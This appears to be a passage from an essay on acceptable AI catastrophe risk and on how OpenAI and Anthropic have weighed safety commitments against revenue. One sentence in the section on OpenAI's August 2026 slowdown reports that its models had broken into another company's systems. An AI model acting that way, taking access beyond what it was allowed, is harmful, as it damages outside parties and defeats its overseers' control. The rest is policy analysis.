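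The weakest number is the 0.1 points. To defend it, they ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The programme would still pay for itself if it worked in one in 1,600. This seems plausible for the whole package, but most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. So we can infer little from the calculation about what AI safety work achieves by itself.

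Shulman and Thornley think governments should adopt only measures that pass this ordinary test, although both care about the far future. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove a government that tried this. The extra spending would also add little safety, because the best precautions already pass the ordinary test and each new one has less risk left to remove. Suppose safer laboratories and an early-warning system would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens, which starts at 1 percent. The first to be adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points, and the second would remove only 0.25.

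Shulman and Thornley would also count whatever citizens are willing to pay to protect future people. An average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges. They want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens and then accept what they are willing to pay. The same restraint seems right for company leaders with strong views about the far future. They may argue for those views, but their views do not entitle them to decide what everyone else should sacrifice or risk.

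### Limits in other industries

Other dangerous industries do have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, gives two examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

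In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. AI experts put it at 3 percent, or about 1 in 2,600 a year. Under the nuclear limits, the superforecasters' figure would require every reasonable precaution, and the experts' figure would be unacceptable. This comparison is strict on AI because it applies the limits for a single plant to the whole industry. But it also ignores that extinction would kill everyone at once, which regulators would surely treat more strictly than the same number of separate deaths.

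AI developers have no agreed limits like these. The review finds that they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger precautions. For example, a company may add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Crossing such a threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on how many people want such a weapon and how well others can stop them. When a model crosses a threshold, some companies say they will stop development or withhold the model, while others move to stricter safeguards. Companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests, although they should under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

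Companies also tend to judge each danger separately. Suppose a model adds a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster through each of four routes, such as cyberattacks and pathogens, and the company's limit for each route is 1 percent. The model passes every check, but the four routes together add a nearly 2 percent chance of disaster. According to the review, company frameworks often do not explain how to combine risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release.

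According to the review, the economists' method, cost-benefit analysis, probably cannot fill the gap either, because it is poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. Jones's results, which range from nothing to a sixth of GDP, support this view. Cost-benefit analysis is better at showing that we spend too little on safety than at showing when a risk has become acceptable.

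### Total risk and marginal risk

Many developers consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a baseline such as the models that rivals already sell. This is reasonable if criminals could get the same help elsewhere.

The trouble is that the baseline moves. Suppose AI causes a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, and each new model raises that by a tenth of its current level. Every company can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference. After 25 releases, however, the risk is

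0.1 × 1.1²⁵ ≈ 1.1 percent a year,

or about 11 times what it was at the start. The review compares this to boiling a frog slowly. It also notes that companies choose different baselines, including their own previous model, what people can do without AI, and earlier states of the world, so nobody can add their figures up.

European transport regulators use a similar test when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The test works for railways because railways are already safe and change slowly. For AI, somebody also has to judge the total risk. A company can answer for the risk it adds, but it cannot control the total. Only a body with authority over all the companies can set and enforce a limit on it.

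### Whether a company may choose for everyone

For now, AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Their best argument for this is that they understand the technology and that legislators act slowly. A law written in 2023 that listed specific dangerous abilities would have been out of date by 2026, and a badly designed limit could block a useful medical tool while allowing a dangerous coding agent.

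Being an expert on how large a risk is does not make someone an expert on how much of it other people should bear. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of disasters, and manufacturers work out how to meet it. This doesn't guarantee safety. The agency let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public body therefore needs enough expertise of its own to check what companies tell it. If legislators need two years to set a limit, a company that moves faster than they can follow has a reason to slow down, although companies usually draw a different conclusion from the slowness of law.

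Aaronson doubts that AI developers need permission to release their models. When people ask who gave OpenAI that right, he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, cars and the internet. He also asks what right anyone has to take AI away from people who want it. He is right about the history, but it only supports releasing products whose harms society can survive. Governments were able to require driving licences and seat belts after cars were already in use, but nobody could correct a technology's problems after it had killed everyone.

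Häggström wants democratic consent instead. He thinks developers owe this to the public even if nothing goes badly wrong, because their success would disrupt every kind of work and transform society. Consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

Democratic consent also has limits. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even perfectly informed American voters could not accept a risk on behalf of a farmer in Kenya, let alone people born in 2300. A majority could also vote to expose a minority to grave danger, and the minority would still have a complaint. But a legislature offers the public safeguards that a company's board does not offer people who own none of its shares. It can hear evidence from people outside the companies, apply one rule to every developer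 and change that rule after a mistake, and voters can remove its members.

Until legislators set a limit on acceptable risk, a company has to choose its own. It can publish its estimate of the total risk it is creating, explain why it considers that risk acceptable, and let financially independent outsiders check the estimate. It should also accept any stricter limit that legislators later set. These steps would give the public a specific level of risk to reject, though they would not mean that the public had consented to it.

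### Polls and a lawsuit

Opinion polls are the closest thing to a public answer so far. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's November 2026 comparison of American surveys included a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

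These results make it hard for a company to claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk. The popularity of chatbots doesn't show acceptance either, since someone who uses one to write letters hasn't agreed to a 2 percent chance of extinction. But the polls can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Someone may say that AI is moving too fast because she fears for her job, and "somewhat concerned" could describe a person who would accept a 1 percent risk or one who would accept none. Neither question mentioned what people would lose if AI development slowed. Polls can give legislators a reason to deal with the problem, but legislators still have to decide how.

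Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that AI could one day destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and lists the development of superintelligence among the practices it calls unlawful (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response.

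The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, so they could not plead ignorance after a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that the risk is unacceptable, because someone can sincerely think a project is dangerous and still worth doing. Using warnings against the people who give them could also leave the public less informed about the risks it faces, because executives may stop talking about extinction if they learn that honesty about it leads to lawsuits.

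A judge can decide whether the companies have broken the law and order them to stop if they have, but she cannot accept a risk on the public's behalf. If the companies win, it will mean only that this California law does not forbid what they are doing. If the groups win, four unelected organisations will have persuaded a state court to halt a technology that affects the whole world, and developers outside the case could carry on. Congress could set limits for every company operating in the United States. Swenson reports that Congress has not yet regulated AI, but that this may change now that Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, have won control.

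## What companies have done when safety conflicted with revenue

Until Congress sets limits on frontier AI, the public depends largely on the limits that developers set for themselves. Those limits don't protect the public if a company drops them when they start to cost money. Some people think companies do hold back even when it hurts their business. Others think safety is a selling point that helps a company attract customers, staff and goodwill from governments. Still others think companies make their promises sincerely but give in to commercial pressure.

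Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because honesty is good for business. His motive does his customers no harm as long as honesty makes him money. An AI company's motive matters because it helps us predict what the company will do when safety is no longer profitable.

A company's motives can't be observed directly, but its actions are evidence of them. A company that cares only about its image has little reason to make a large sacrifice that outsiders can't see. A company that gives in to pressure will tend to change a rule shortly before having to follow it.

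### OpenAI's charter and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it said that its primary duty was to humanity and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful rival with the right values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Few companies have promised anything like this. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are careful enough and close enough, so outsiders would rarely be able to show that it had broken the promise.

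In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which is also when a few owners might come to dominate everyone else.

By 2025 investors wanted ordinary shares. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It completed the restructuring in October, turning the business into a public benefit corporation and removing the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit received about 26 percent of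 the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general also obtained a condition that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against shareholders' returns. Another condition lets a committee of the non-profit's board stop a release. These powers are formally strong, but the non-profit's and the company's boards at first had almost the same members.

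OpenAI gave up its limit on profits when investors objected. The non-profit kept control at least partly because two public officials could have challenged the change, so its continued control is weak evidence that OpenAI would have restrained itself without that pressure.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It later described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a new version. A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, had reported that Amodei admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

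Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new texts. The main differences are:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | Pause development and release, with an exception for reckless rivals | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft of models by hostile states | Required for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
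| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Make the case that risks are acceptable | No such duty; the next threshold is AI that doubles the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, plus public safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly by arguing that a careful company which stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The company also cited a RAND report which found that no one could yet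 meet the highest standard of security against theft.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, and I see why it is better to be honest about a promise nobody expects to keep.

 

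They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or the board's approval before it releases very capable models. Neither would have burdened the company much, so competition does not explain why it left them out.

The timing supports the view that Anthropic gave way under pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later it removed that capability threshold. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard, it had also narrowed the standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified this change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get around its safeguards in other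 ways. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

However, the old policy changed Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company introduced filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain the models were dangerous enough to require them. It says the cost was reasonable. The policy therefore worked while compliance was affordable, but Anthropic rewrote it before compliance became very expensive.

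The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. The 2023 version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and in 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". That impression probably helped the company gain staff and trust, so Anthropic should have corrected it sooner.

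Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have good safeguards. The first condition will seldom be met, because by Amodei's own account American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise resembles the conditional offer that the five labs owed one another, but Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition is met, so its rivals cannot easily rely on the promise.

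### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

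Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME). Many tasks involving Astra also remained paused, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

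OpenAI said that these measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figure. It evidently stayed competitive despite the slowdown. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 percent that quarter, to $10 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the same quarter.

OpenAI did what its framework required before its tests had settled the question, which is some evidence that the framework is not only marketing. But the company also had selfish reasons to act. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and a model that can attack almost anyone could also attack OpenAI. The episode is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI treats dangers that could soon hurt the company than of how it would treat a danger to people in 2300.

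### Anthropic's six-week delay

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised in September, according to Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which it had not promised to do. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

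We can make a rough estimate of what this might cost. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Suppose it would go on growing at that rate, and that the delay pushes all growth back by six of the quarter's 13 weeks. Revenue would then be lower by

1 − 1 ÷ 1.45^(6/13) ≈ 16 percent,

or more than $2.5 billion in a quarter of that size. The real cost is probably smaller, because sales of existing models can keep growing. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so the delay did not threaten its survival.

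Even a fraction of $2.5 billion is a lot to give up voluntarily, so the delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pay for safety. But outsiders cannot easily check a delay measured against a company's private schedule, since projects often run late for ordinary reasons. Protecting a model from theft also protects the company's most valuable property, and Amodei announced the delay himself in an essay that presents Anthropic as an example to others. The embedded evaluators could help by confirming when the company had planned to start and why it waited.

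Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but hardly enough for research he thinks could take an extra year or two.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's share prospectus became public in late October 2026, and its shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei's essay of 30 November. Mills reported that OpenAI was also preparing to go public in September, and that both companies faced pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

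Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words on risks, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these risks include the danger that Anthropic's own technology poses to humanity. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic nevertheless plays down both this danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company with a great mission.

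He reads Anthropic as telling investors that, apart from the embedded evaluators, it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, Amodei revealed that the company had unilaterally delayed a model by six weeks. The two statements are compatible if six weeks is too short to count as slowing the frontier, but then the delay is a smaller sacrifice than it first appears.

Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wants laws to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Anthropic could pursue both aims by keeping people in charge. But if human supervision made the work much slower, it would conflict with what the company had told its investors about having to move quickly.

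The company's spending plans add to this pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic calls its safety roadmap targets public goals rather than hard commitments, whereas suppliers can usually sue a customer that does not pay. A long pause would therefore become much harder to afford as the bills arrived.

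Anthropic's founders are in a better position than most executives to put safety first. A special class of share will let them largely run the company indefinitely, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Rauterberg expected ExxonMobil's managers to be replaced for giving up profits, but ordinary shareholders would struggle to replace Anthropic's founders for that reason. They would also struggle to stop the founders from taking a reckless risk.

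In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus helps people decide whether to buy shares, so a disaster matters there only as far as it would hurt the company. A public version would have to include the losses that Anthropic could never pay for.

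### How much the safety frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each score. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

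They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent overall if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion. The table compares such a company with the typical one in each area.

| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

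The gap weakens the excuse that competition makes better promises impossible, since each of these practices has already been promised by at least one competitor. Adopting all of them at once might still be expensive, but the gap is largest for governance, which includes cheap steps such as appointing a senior risk officer. Most companies scored zero on that step, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

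Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" to leave themselves free to decide later on steps as important as a pause. Some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Anthropic at least published its reasons for the 2026 rewrite.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. They also depend on the scorers' judgment and on a benchmark that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped design. Still, vague promises make it hard to show that a company has broken them. California's law on frontier AI may encourage vagueness, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter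 rate.

### Which risks large companies admit

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied a much wider group, made up of the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from each company. They used a language model to search for passages that acknowledged any of the 24 AI risks from their survey of experts, and people checked the results.

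Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent, plus or minus about eight points, which implies that roughly 65 percent of the other 900 acknowledged none. Some of these may hardly use AI. More surprisingly, companies that the experts considered more responsible for a risk were no more likely to mention it.

Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company of any kind mentioned the concentration of power or the danger of racing. Companies mostly acknowledged familiar problems for which customers and regulators already hold them to account, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and said much less about harms to society as a whole.

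Saeri and colleagues' sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed its shares at the time. A company that doesn't mention a risk may also still be managing it. But disclosure can change conduct. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies. A similar rule for AI might achieve less, because misalignment is harder to measure than emissions.

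### What employees say

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His account is unusually direct evidence because he helped lead the team that was supposed to receive it.

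Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later released former staff from such agreements. Because he was willing to lose the money, his warnings are hard to dismiss as self-promotion, though his forecasts may still be wrong. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, and it lets them report violations anonymously.

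In November 2026, employees of two AI companies told Axios that their employers could not safely release their strongest models. They took less personal risk because they were anonymous, but many employees own shares that would lose value if releases stopped, which gave them a financial reason to say the opposite. They also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, but that was a prediction, and both companies had slowed some of their work that year. Their doubts about the models are more informative, because they have used models that outsiders have never seen.

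### Restraint, marketing and pressure

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Nolan reports is among the risks listed in the company's prospectus, is the hardest case to explain as marketing. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic may have won some admirers, but there are easier ways for a company to improve its image than a long legal fight with its own government. The case also bears on lock-in, since mass surveillance could help a regime stay in power.

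These companies have sometimes given up money for safety, but they have been more willing to accept a cost when they could see how large it was than to keep an open-ended promise. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed a model for six, and each could decide when to resume. Anthropic's old promise to pause might have required it to stop for years, and OpenAI's cap on profits might have cost investors trillions of dollars. Both companies dropped those promises before having to act on them.

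An executive who sincerely believes that her company makes AI safer will usually find a six-week delay reasonable and a two-year delay self-defeating, even if the danger requires two years. A company that wants the public to rely on a promise of longer delays could let an outside party enforce it. Anthropic, for example, could give an independent body the power to decide when its conditions for a delay have been met. OpenAI had to accept outside enforcement when two attorneys general set conditions on its restructuring.
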